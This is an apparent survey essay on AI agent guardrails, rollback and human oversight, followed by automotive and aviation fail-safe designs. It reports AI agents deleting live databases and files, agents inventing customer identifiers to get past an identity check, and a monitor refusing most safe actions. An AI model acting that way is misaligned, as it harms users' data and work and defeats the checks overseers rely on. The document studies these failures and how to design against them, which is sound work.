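In the driving task, a simulated car moved at constant speed along a short road with two round obstacles. At each step, the model read a description of the car's position and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car failed if it hit an obstacle or left the road. Pandya and colleagues describe the task as a standard toy problem and do not suggest that language models should drive real cars. The task let them train a nearly ideal filter with access to the simulator's true state and compare the other filters with it.

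The table shows the results when each controller steered for the whole journey.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Recovery policy trained on that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Recovery guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Recovery policy trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
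| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

Using text alone, the recovery guardrail performed nearly as well as the filter with access to the true state. The comparison with GPT-5 is much less even, because the guardrail was trained in the same simulator, with the same two obstacles in the same places, while GPT-5 had only a prompt and almost no time to reason. The result shows the benefit of training on consequences, but it is weak evidence about how well a large model could learn to recover.

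GPT-5 was also a very cautious monitor. It rejected 94 per cent of the actions after which the best recovery policy could still have kept the car safe, while the recovery guardrail rejected 1 per cent of them.

The recovery guardrail had the opposite weakness. It flagged only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed (a true negative rate of 0.56) and passed the rest as safe. Its safety values were close to those of the nearly ideal filter, but its steering was slightly worse, so it tended to pass actions from which a better policy could recover but its own could not. A designer could make it intervene earlier, and more often, by requiring a score above some positive number instead of above zero.

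### Why stopping had the lowest failure rate

Pandya and colleagues then let three open models of increasing size drive, with a guardrail that took over only when its monitor detected danger. They compared this guardrail with LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. LlamaGuard has no recovery policy, so it ended the simulation when it detected danger.

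This flag-and-stop guardrail had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended before a crash could be recorded, whereas a real car would have kept moving. The guardrail's success rate was no higher than the unprotected models', since it never helped a car past an obstacle. The recovery guardrail had the highest success rate with all three models. The low failure rate of flag-and-stop would be a benefit for an agent that can safely abandon its task, so a test should record what happens to the surroundings after the agent stops.

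Giving LlamaGuard a recovery policy did not raise the success rate much either. Pandya and colleagues used the policy that had reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of journeys when it steered throughout, but LlamaGuard checked only one action ahead and handed over control too late to save the car. The recovery guardrail learned its monitor and its steering together, so it could intervene while steering could still help.

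### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping task, the agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. An agent that refused to touch the cart would have failed. The recovery guardrail and GPT-4o each succeeded on seven of the eight starting carts, while three small Llama models succeeded on four or five. With so few carts, the lead over the best small model was only two carts. GPT-4o matched the guardrail without any special training, perhaps because shopping is common in the text it learned from.

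In the third task, the guardrail could act only by advising a driver, played by another language model. The driver failed in 54.7 per cent of journeys without advice and in 25.4 per cent when the guardrail gave advice on detecting danger. When Pandya and colleagues told the simulated driver to heed only urgent advice, failures fell much less, from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent, even though the guardrail learned to stress the danger and put its instructions in capital letters. The researchers also gave the guardrail the correct steering direction, so the task tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out where to steer.

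### Newer tests

GPT-5 and GPT-4o are now several generations old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's September 2026 model is significantly less likely than its predecessor to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as those that cause data loss. The driving scores are therefore weak evidence about current models. The results on stopping and late monitoring should remain more relevant, because they depend on what the guardrail could do and when it acted.

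Later tests used office software instead of simulated roads. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) tested blocking on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, using two fairly small open models. Their checks stopped up to 94 per cent of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks safely. The models often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates the certainty of this finding as very low because nobody has independently replicated it. Refusing was also fairly safe in these tasks, since the customer usually just has to wait.

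*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests agents after a fault has occurred. In one example, an agent renews a $1,200 subscription. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer pays twice, and if it gives up, it has no record of the payment.

They ran each task twice, with and without a fault, and measured recovery only on tasks that the agent could complete without the fault. The table combines the results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on four tasks. An *idempotency key* is a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

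| When the fault struck | Simple retry | Retry with idempotency key | Check first, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 46% | 75% |

When the fault occurred partway through, checking first was successful in only one of the four tasks, a cloud deployment, where a public catalogue showed that the new service was already running. In another task, a leftover lock file blocked every further change to a code repository, and the recovery method had no step to remove it. Sah and colleagues conclude that observing the problem is not enough if the agent has no permitted way to repair it.

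Recovery depended more on the servers than on the method of retrying. Across all 12 tasks in the main test, the two models recovered from a lost confirmation 21 per cent of the time with simple retries and 33 per cent with keys, because only three tasks used servers that recognised the keys. When Sah and colleagues made every server recognise them, recovery rose to 97 per cent with no duplicated actions. Twelve tasks is a small sample. A fixed program around the model also chose how to retry, so the test measures the available recovery actions more than the models' judgement. This makes it useful evidence for designers that the same agent can be safe or dangerous depending on what its tools can do.

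### Restrictions that only tighten

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a very different safeguard, the *Agent Viability Framework*. It applies Aubin's viability theory to statistics about the agent's behaviour, such as its mix of tool calls. It requires the system to monitor the agent continuously, predict when its behaviour will cross a limit, and intervene only by restricting the agent further.

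Their software, RiskGate, combines the distances to several limits into an index between −1 and 1. It fits a straight line to the last 50 values and calculates when the line will reach zero. An index of 0.6 that is falling by 0.017 a second will get there in about 35 seconds. If the index drops below 0.3, or the predicted time is too short, a controller tightens the thresholds so that the system blocks more actions. If u stands for the current thresholds, with lower values being stricter, the controller may choose from

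{u′ : u′ ≤ u} ∪ {STOP}

STOP is a kill switch that the controller uses when it has reached a limit and cannot tighten any further. A person then has to take over.

Marín and Chaudhary prove that the controller can always keep the system in a viable set. But they count a state as viable whenever the kill switch has been used, so the proof would also cover a system that shut down immediately. They call the theorem "deliberately weak" and leave open whether tightening can keep an agent within its limits without a shutdown. The proof also does not cover the agent's surroundings. If the agent stops while a fault is corrupting a database, the framework counts the state as viable even though the records are lost.

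Tightening the limits shrinks the viability kernel unless it passes the no-loss test, and the framework does not check whether it does. The framework may also tighten the limits during an emergency, when the agent most needs its options, because the agent then behaves unusually. Suppose repair commands normally make up one in 1,000 of an agent's tool calls, but 40 of the last 200 during a fault. RiskGate measures such changes by *KL divergence*, which is about 1.3 bits in this case, far more than chance would produce. The controller could then start blocking the repairs.

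The rewards that RiskGate uses to tune its thresholds don't depend on how much harm an action could do. They are 1.5 for blocking a real anomaly, 0.5 for correctly allowing an action, −1 for missing an anomaly and −2 for a false alarm. With these values, blocking has the higher expected reward only when an anomaly is more likely than not. For an action that could destroy a company's records, a designer would want to block at a much lower probability.

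The argument for allowing limits only to tighten is that attackers could exploit a way to loosen them. Someone who steals the credentials for an emergency override can loosen the defences while they still appear to be on. An attacker might also manipulate a system that relaxes its thresholds automatically. This is a good reason to tighten limits on actions that no emergency requires, such as sending customer data to a new address. For rollback, the designer has to weigh the risk of stolen credentials against the risk of having no rollback during a fault. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that only an operator can reverse excessive tightening. They support the framework with published failure cases and two worked examples but leave empirical evaluation for later, so there is no evidence yet of how often it would prevent harm or block a repair.

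### Undo, rollback and transactions

An agent that can reverse its actions has more recoverable states, so it can make more mistakes and still recover. But few researchers have built this ability into agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer works had a mechanism for undoing effects outside the agent, such as payments.

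Several recent systems borrow from databases, where a *transaction* is a group of changes that either all take effect or all get cancelled. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance, such as a refund for a payment, and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions taken, and a separate undo agent reverses a batch of them if the batch has made the situation worse. *POLAR* itself works out a recovery sequence before an action goes ahead, so that a person can inspect the sequence before approving the action. It checks the sequence against the current state without fully simulating the state after the action, so the sequence could still fail when it is needed.

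The agent's memory also has to match the restored environment. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that correcting an agent's information does not restore files it has changed, and that restoring the files may leave its notes out of date. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent and its environment to the same earlier point but keeps a record of the failed attempt, so the agent can try something else.

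*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A backup satisfies only the first condition. An agent with a backup but no permission to restore it cannot undo the change, and a backup cannot erase what people learned from an email they have read.

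The researchers classified 536 tools that agents use on a scale from R0 (tools that only read) to R4 (tools with effects that can't be undone, such as disclosure). Of the 203 tools above R0, they put 31 in the class for effects that can be reversed exactly and 115 in R4. These labels are drafts and may be too optimistic. When one researcher reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only half of the new ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the others were more severe.

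Undoing an action can also cause harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer added a paragraph, and the agent then restored its saved copy. This returned the file exactly to its original state but deleted the new paragraph. A merge that compared the versions kept the new paragraph when the two edits were in separate places and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row that someone else had since added. Rolling back is therefore safest soon after the mistake, before others have made further changes.

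Some actions can also be undone only for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every service give an agent instructions for undoing a request and a deadline for doing so. If a task uses three services whose actions can be undone for 48 hours, one hour and ten minutes, the agent can undo the whole task only within the first ten minutes. An agent given these deadlines can check its work before they pass, or leave the least reversible step until last.

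Training can make agents better at reversing their own work. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to revert its own changes after long tasks while protecting the user's, and that it did this much better than the previous model. But in tests based on OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own. An agent that makes this mistake during a rollback may delete the user's work.

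### Incidents with software agents

Reported accidents mostly involve agents that could do too much. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker, although Cyera sells security products and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

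In these cases, a tighter limit on deletion would have prevented the damage, and working backups would have reduced it. The two safeguards are compatible, because a designer can forbid an agent from deleting live data or backups and still let it restore them.

Drastic repairs are riskier to allow, because an agent may attempt them after a false alarm, as Replit's agent possibly did.

It is hard to find clear cases in which an agent had the right repair available but was forbidden to use it. The closest is PocketOS, where only Railway's engineers could restore the deleted data. Such cases may be rare because companies still give few agents responsibility for emergencies. They may also go unnoticed because a company that loses data to a software fault is likely to blame the fault rather than the missing permission. The evidence that blocked repairs cause harm therefore comes mainly from tests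 such as *UndoBench* and from the mathematics.

### Keeping emergency powers with people

These incidents are a reason to let only people use the most drastic commands. An agent may misread the situation, as Claude Opus 5 did, or wrongly believe that recovery is impossible, as Replit's agent did. People can also look outside the system for help, as in the PocketOS case. And an attacker who takes control of an agent gains only the powers that the agent has.

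OpenAI says that when it runs GPT-6 Astra internally, its monitoring system pages staff, who can stop the model's work if necessary. Stopping an agent is a sensible emergency measure when the agent itself is doing harm, but it does not repair a fault that continues without the agent.

People are also slow compared with software. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent took nine seconds to delete PocketOS's database. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a user who took ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost about 4,700 files.

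Asking for approval in advance avoids the race, but it takes up people's attention. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks through a system that requires a person's approval before any action that is hard to reverse. It would have sent 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them, much as Uber's operators stopped watching the road.

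Reserving an emergency repair for a person is safe only if that person can notice the problem, decide and act before the state becomes doomed. Suppose an agent discovers at 1.50 a.m. that errors are entering a database, and the nightly backup will replace the last good copy at 2 a.m. An engineer who needs 15 minutes to respond will be too late, although the agent could have rolled the database back at once.

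Letting the agent postpone the backup by an hour gives the engineer time to decide whether to roll back. If the delay turns out to be unnecessary, the company has a slightly older backup for an hour, whereas an unnecessary rollback could erase a day's work.

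## Designs that reserve full authority for emergencies

A car about to hit something cannot wait 15 minutes for an engineer, so its designers must decide in advance which limits it may exceed and when. Several teams have built controllers that drive or fly gently in normal conditions and respond much more strongly in danger. Researchers have tested these in a BMW and a driving simulator, and the US Air Force has used one in its F-16 fighters since 2014.

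The alternative is to always brake gently and start early. In *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, Jin (2025) proves that a car can follow traffic without hitting anything or braking harder than a comfort limit, given reasonable starting conditions. The car calculates where the vehicle ahead would stop if it braked, and leaves enough room for its own reaction time and a comfortable stop. Jin supports the proofs with simulations but not road tests. However, a car can't brake early enough when another driver cuts in close ahead.

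### Cruise control that brakes by degrees

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car behind slower traffic. Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek, in *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control*, divide this job between a comfort controller, which normally drives, and an emergency controller that they have proved safe. Ten times a second, the program calculates what would happen if the car followed the comfort controller for one more step and then started emergency braking, assuming that the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. If the car would still stop behind that vehicle, the comfort controller stays in charge. Otherwise, emergency braking begins.

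The proof does not depend on how the comfort controller works, so a manufacturer could replace the controller with a neural network, or update it over the air, without certifying the car's safety again.

Comparing stopping points is enough to rule out a collision only if the vehicle ahead can brake harder than the car behind it. In a counterexample from Althoff and colleagues, a car travelling at 40 metres per second brakes at 10 metres per second squared. The vehicle 20 metres ahead is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Measured from the car's starting point, the car would stop after 80 metres and the other vehicle after 87, but they collide after 1.3 seconds, while both are still moving. The program therefore uses a maximum braking rate of 10.5 metres per second squared for other vehicles, slightly higher than the car's own maximum of 10.

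Emergency braking builds up gradually. The designer chooses how the jerk develops, and in the tests it increased to 10 metres per second cubed until the car was braking at full strength. With a constant jerk of 10, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 29.6 metres to stop, compared with 20 metres if full braking were instant. The safety check includes the extra distance, so the car keeps a longer gap and the gradual start does not cause a collision. Uber's jerk limit in Tempe was dangerous because nothing made the software act earlier to compensate for it.

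The gradual start is useful because most emergencies are mild. The check assumes that the vehicle ahead is braking as hard as possible, which is rarely true. While the car brakes, the program keeps searching for a safe way to return to the comfort controller, and it usually finds one before braking reaches full strength. In a motorway simulation where another vehicle cut in, the car braked with its maximum jerk for only 0.3 seconds.

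A vehicle that cuts in can leave the car too close to guarantee a safe stop, through no fault of its own. Full braking at that moment would endanger the traffic behind, so the program gives the car a set time to restore the gap. It drops its limits in order:

1. It first looks for a way to restore the gap in time within the limits on jerk and acceleration.
2. If there is none, it drops the jerk limit.
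3. If a collision is unavoidable even then, it brakes fully at once to reduce the impact.

Uber's software lacked the last step in Tempe. All three steps rest on the assumption that the vehicle cutting in will not brake harder than 2 metres per second squared. If it brakes harder, the car may take longer to restore a safe gap, or may hit the other vehicle.

### The user study

Althoff and colleagues tested the system on 31 people at BMW, in a driving simulator with a real cockpit and three screens. Each participant tried the new system and a conventional one that kept a gap of 1.8 seconds and did not account for vehicles cutting in. Participants only had to steer, but could also brake. The table gives their average ratings, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

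| Scenario | Feeling of safety: new system | Feeling of safety: conventional | Comfort: new system | Comfort: conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes fully | 4.16 | 4.13 | 3.87 | 3.58 |
| The vehicle ahead swerves, revealing a stationary one | 4.19 | 3.58 | 4.16 | 2.52 |
| A slower vehicle cuts in aggressively | 3.68 | 3.06 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| A faster vehicle cuts in smoothly | 4.94 | 3.97 | 4.68 | 2.19 |
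| The car reaches a traffic jam at top speed | 2.32 | 1.97 | 2.10 | 1.87 |

The new system had the higher average in every row. Althoff and colleagues report that seven of the ten differences are statistically significant. With ten comparisons, some are likely to look significant by chance, and only three would pass a stricter test that corrects for this: comfort in the second scenario and both ratings in the fourth. These are still good evidence that a car can have a proven emergency response without becoming unpleasant in ordinary traffic.

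The study is much weaker evidence about the emergency braking. The simulator did not move, so nobody felt the deceleration. When both systems had to brake fully for the vehicle ahead, the participants hardly noticed a difference.

The traffic jam was the hardest scenario for passengers. About three-quarters of them wanted to intervene but held back, whichever system was driving, and they rated the braking as late. A late stop can feel unsafe even when the car is guaranteed to stop in time, and a passenger who grabs the controls in fright could interfere with a manoeuvre that would have worked.

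### Fail-safe trajectories on a real car

A car with only this cruise control can brake but not swerve. Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* describes a similar check for a car that steers itself. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path based on what other road users will probably do. A second program calculates all the places they could reach without breaking traffic law, and finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car could still avoid all of them. It then plans an emergency path, called a *fail-safe trajectory*, from that point to a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.

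The car may follow the proposed path only if it is paired with a verified emergency path. The program keeps planning new pairs of paths as the car drives. If it cannot verify a new pair in time, the car continues on the last verified pair, including its emergency path. The car always has a verified plan because it starts from a standstill, which is safe, and each step leaves it with one.

The backup set method also checks for a way out at each moment, but with a fallback policy fixed in advance. Pek and Althoff's program plans a new emergency path for each situation and can choose between braking and steering. It tries braking first because passengers prefer it. If braking is not enough, it calculates the sideways acceleration needed to reach the next lane:

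sideways acceleration = 2d/(t − δ)²

Here d is the sideways distance, t is the time until the collision and δ is the delay before the steering responds. The car is assumed to start with no sideways speed. To move 3.5 metres sideways in 1.5 seconds with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car needs a sideways acceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared. The tyres share their grip between steering and braking, so if they can provide 8 metres per second squared in total, 6.4 is left for braking.

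Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series at up to 15 metres per second, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. In one, they replaced the ordinary planner with a deliberately bad one that chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The car accelerated towards a foam model of another car, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it just in front of the model. In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the hard shoulder. In a third, it changed lanes to avoid a foam pedestrian.

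These results show that a real car can follow emergency paths planned in a few hundredths of a second. But the emergencies were staged, and the moving vehicle existed only in the software. In the pedestrian test, the researchers timed the pedestrian's entry into the lane so that the car would have to swerve.

The car also did not have its full braking power in reserve, because the experiments limited braking to 4 metres per second squared while allowing sideways acceleration of up to 8. At 12.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car needs 23.3 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle but only 15.4 metres to move one lane sideways. If it could also brake at 8, it would stop in 13.5 metres, so at this speed a swerve is the last resort only because of the limit on braking.

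### How often the check intervened needlessly

A system that prepares for everything other drivers could legally do may intervene far too often. To test for this, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driving a 17-kilometre route between two BMW sites near Munich four times in afternoon traffic. They then ran the recordings through their program to see when it would have taken over.

They report results from the drive with the most interventions. Of 6,157 checks, 101 failed (1.64 per cent), and they judged 47 of these justified. In 26 of the 47, the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. Another 18 came from uncertainty about the surroundings, and three from a pedestrian who stepped into the road. The other 54 failures, or 0.87 per cent of all checks, were false alarms. The program lacked the right-of-way rules in 33 of them, its solver failed in 14, and a vehicle had left the mapped area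 in seven.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) concludes that tests with recorded traffic show no overly conservative behaviour. Its percentages are based on individual checks, about four a second, rather than on interventions. The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds, or about seven checks, so the 54 false alarms must have come from at least eight separate interventions. On a drive of about 25 minutes, there would have been at least one about every three minutes.

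The longest intervention would have slowed the car by 30 per cent. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed it immediately. But at the average speed of the drives, the car would have lost 3.7 metres per second in 1.75 seconds, a slowdown only a little milder than the false ones Tesla drivers complained about. Better maps and right-of-way rules should remove most of these errors. The recordings cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to the braking.

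### Which rules give way first

The BMW avoided a collision by swerving onto the shoulder, where driving is normally forbidden. *MPC with Integrated Evasive Maneuvers for Failure-safe Automated Driving* (Skibik, Vinod and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller with separate limits for normal driving and for evasion. The table lists the limits used in simulation.

| Limit | Normal driving | Evasion |
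|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.4 g | 0.85 g |
| Steering wheel angle | 75 degrees either way | 135 degrees either way |
| Speed of turning the wheel | 50 degrees a second | No limit |
| Position in the road | Within 2 metres of the lane centre | Up to 6 metres to one side |

These limits are ranked. Avoiding the obstacle comes first, and the car may break comfort limits and some road rules to do it. It must still stay within the evasion limits, partly so that the model used to plan the manoeuvre remains accurate.

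The normal controller may enter only states from which an evasion would succeed. In the simulation, the car travelled at 20 metres per second and had to be ready for a stationary obstacle to appear 40 metres ahead at any moment. Braking at 0.85 g, it can stop in 24 metres, but at 0.4 g it would need 51. A car limited to 0.4 g would therefore have to slow to about 17.7 metres per second to stop within 40 metres. Reserving hard braking for emergencies lets the car drive faster in normal conditions without making the ride less comfortable.

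Skibik and colleagues then made the possible obstacle 8 metres wide, too wide to steer round from the centre of the lane. The controller drove off-centre before any obstacle appeared, so that a swerve would still work. Preparing for an emergency can change normal driving slightly even though the emergency limits are wide. The experiment does not show how the car would recognise an emergency, because Skibik and colleagues leave the detector to other work.

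A designer can also penalise exceeding some limits instead of switching between two sets of limits. Pek and Althoff's braking plans treat moderate deceleration limits as preferences. The program may exceed the first for a small penalty and the second for a penalty that grows faster, which favours long, steady braking over a short, sharp stop. Only the final limit is absolute, so comfort affects which safe plan the car chooses but never rules out the only safe plan.

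In *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Beyerer, Doll and colleagues consider a car that loses all electrical power, for example in a lightning strike. Full braking is not always the best response, because it could cause a rear-end collision or a skid, or leave the car on a railway crossing. While everything still works, their planner chooses the best braking strength for the current situation several times a second and sets a hydraulic valve to match. If the power fails, the valve applies that much pressure to the brakes. They built a prototype and tested it on closed roads and in simulation. In one simulated case, a car joining a motorway at 60 kilometres an hour stopped gently enough to avoid being hit from behind.

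### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force ranks its priorities differently. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to fly into the ground, as it did in the 2016 rescue of an unconscious student described in the first section. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the system's three design principles in order of importance: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions.

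The system's purpose comes last because earlier systems had failed due to false alarms. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identifies excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of those earlier systems, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. Pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off, and they would probably do so much of the time if it often interrupted low flying, leaving themselves unprotected.

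The developers therefore measured how late a recovery had to start for pilots to accept it. Test pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The tests gave the latest moment at which an automatic recovery would still annoy a pilot. The system has to act between that moment and the last one at which the aircraft could clear the ground, a period called the *nuisance budget*.

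Earlier developers defined a nuisance by height above the ground. Time is a better measure because the same height may be safe in level flight and fatal in a steep dive. Lyons and colleagues report that pilots accepted a recovery if it was "aggressive and timely". A gentle recovery would have to begin earlier, when the pilot might still be flying low on purpose.

Even so, the system does not use the aircraft's full capability. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, whereas, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the student in 2016 had lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. Under the first principle, the system must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Pilots also know the manoeuvre from their training, and Lyons and colleagues found that this familiarity made them trust it more.

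The gentler pull loses more height. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 300 metres per second loses roughly 670 metres while pulling out at 5 g, and 380 at 8 g, so the 5 g recovery has to start more than a second earlier. That is acceptable if the recovery still starts late enough not to be a nuisance to the pilot, and the flight tests suggest that it does.

Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. The system's record in service is also good, although counts of the aircraft and pilots saved differ. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) quotes an official who put the number of people saved at 15.

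Saves are hard to count, partly because a conscious pilot might have pulled up in time without the system. The system activated in three F-22s between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop it, considered one of the three a definite save, while the Air Force's safety centre counted all three. Even the lowest total is strong evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has no other way to survive. These counts exclude needless recoveries in service, so the evidence that those are rare comes mainly from test pilots. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 of them, who said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

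Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust Auto GCAS to always save them may fly more aggressively. The display shows two arrowheads that move toward each other as a recovery approaches, and pilots could use them to judge how much closer to the ground they can fly.

The same approach may suit small civilian aircraft. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the US aviation regulator, describes 53 test flights, totalling 61 hours, with few nuisance activations. It proposes that regulators set limits on both unsafe behaviour and nuisance activations. Sixty-one hours is too short to measure rare errors in a fleet that flies millions of hours.

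### Limits that stay on: the Hudson ditching

Airbus takes the opposite approach in its airliners. Its flight computers apply *envelope protection*, a set of limits that the pilot normally cannot exceed, even in an emergency. One limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because the wing stalls and loses lift if that angle is too large.

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese after leaving New York, lost thrust in both engines and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (2010), the aircraft was flying slowly enough in the last 150 feet of the descent to activate the angle-of-attack protection. In the last 50 feet, the captain pulled the control stick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the landing.

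The protection helped because the captain could pull back as hard as possible without risking a stall. A stall at that height would probably have dropped the aircraft onto the water, and the captain had no time to search for the exact limit. But the protection also includes features that can damp the pilot's commands. The Board found that these features kept the aircraft from reaching the largest angle of attack its normal control rules allow, but also that the aircraft gave the maximum performance for its weight and configuration at that time.

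The aircraft hit the water descending at about 12.5 feet a second, much faster than the 3.5 assumed in its ditching certification, and the impact tore open the rear of the fuselage. It is unclear from this how much the damping contributed, because the aircraft was also flying slowly and without engine power. The stall limit follows from physics, and lifting it would have been dangerous. But the damping is a choice about how the aircraft handles, so a designer could relax it close to the surface while keeping the stall limit. The designer would then need to test that pilots did not overcorrect during ordinary landings.

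### A legal threshold for emergency braking

Regulators also separate normal from emergency manoeuvres. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. If the system detects that the car will soon reach the end of a motorway, for example, it must ask the driver in good time to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car slows down in a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

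Different rules apply to an *emergency manoeuvre*, which begins when a collision is imminent. The regulation defines a collision as imminent if the car cannot avoid it by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. The car may then brake as hard as it can, or swerve if appropriate, and must continue the manoeuvre until the danger has passed or the driver switches the system off.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, the threshold is 40 metres away. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs only 25 metres to stop. The software therefore has 15 metres, or three-quarters of a second, in which it is allowed to brake hard and can still avoid the collision. Uber's software in Tempe had no such margin, because it recognised an emergency only when avoiding a collision required braking beyond the software's own limits.

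The number makes the rule easy to test, but the software still has to estimate the distance and speeds and determine whether the obstacle is real. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, it will calculate that no braking is needed.

### Who decides, and what happens after a mistake

All these designs depend on something to recognise an emergency. The table compares the triggers and what follows if they are wrong.

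| Design | What starts the emergency response | After a false alarm | After a missed emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | The program cannot guarantee a stop behind the vehicle ahead | The car brakes gradually, usually for a moment | The comfort controller keeps driving |
| Fail-safe trajectories | The program cannot verify a new plan in time | The car follows its last emergency path until a new plan passes | The car follows a plan with an emergency path that may be blocked |
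| Separate evasion limits | A failure detector reports danger | The car brakes hard or swerves for nothing | The car keeps to its normal limits |
| Hydraulic emergency stop | An electronic "all is well" signal stops | The car brakes to a halt at the strength already set | The brakes do not engage |
| Auto GCAS | The predicted path meets the ground, with almost no time left | The aircraft pulls up at 5 g unless the pilot overrides it | The pilot has to recover alone |
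| Airbus envelope protection | The angle of attack passes a threshold | The pilot loses some control | The aircraft may stall |
| UN Regulation 157 | Braking below 5 m/s² cannot prevent a collision | The car brakes hard in front of following traffic | The car drives on while its driver may be looking elsewhere |

The two Munich designs have a safer default than a danger detector, which lets the car continue unless it finds a reason to act. Their programs let the car continue only if they can verify that it will remain safe, so a software failure leads to braking instead of a crash. However, any rule or fact missing from the program can cause a false alarm, as the missing right-of-way rules did near Munich.

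This protection does not cover errors in perception, because Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. Their method also starts by predicting only legal movements and adjusts when someone breaks the law. The woman in Tempe was crossing illegally, and the car's software repeatedly misjudged what she was and where she was going. A program that verified its plans using that information could have approved a path straight through her. To guard against such errors, it would have to assume that any object it could not identify might move in any direction, which would cause more false alarms.

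Auto GCAS can act at the last moment because it predicts something much simpler than a pedestrian's behavior. The ground does not move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and engineers know how the aircraft responds to a pull-up. Waiting therefore loses little accuracy and avoids most unnecessary activations. A car that waited as long for a pedestrian to decide what to do would often act too late, so road systems need to act while their predictions are still uncertain.

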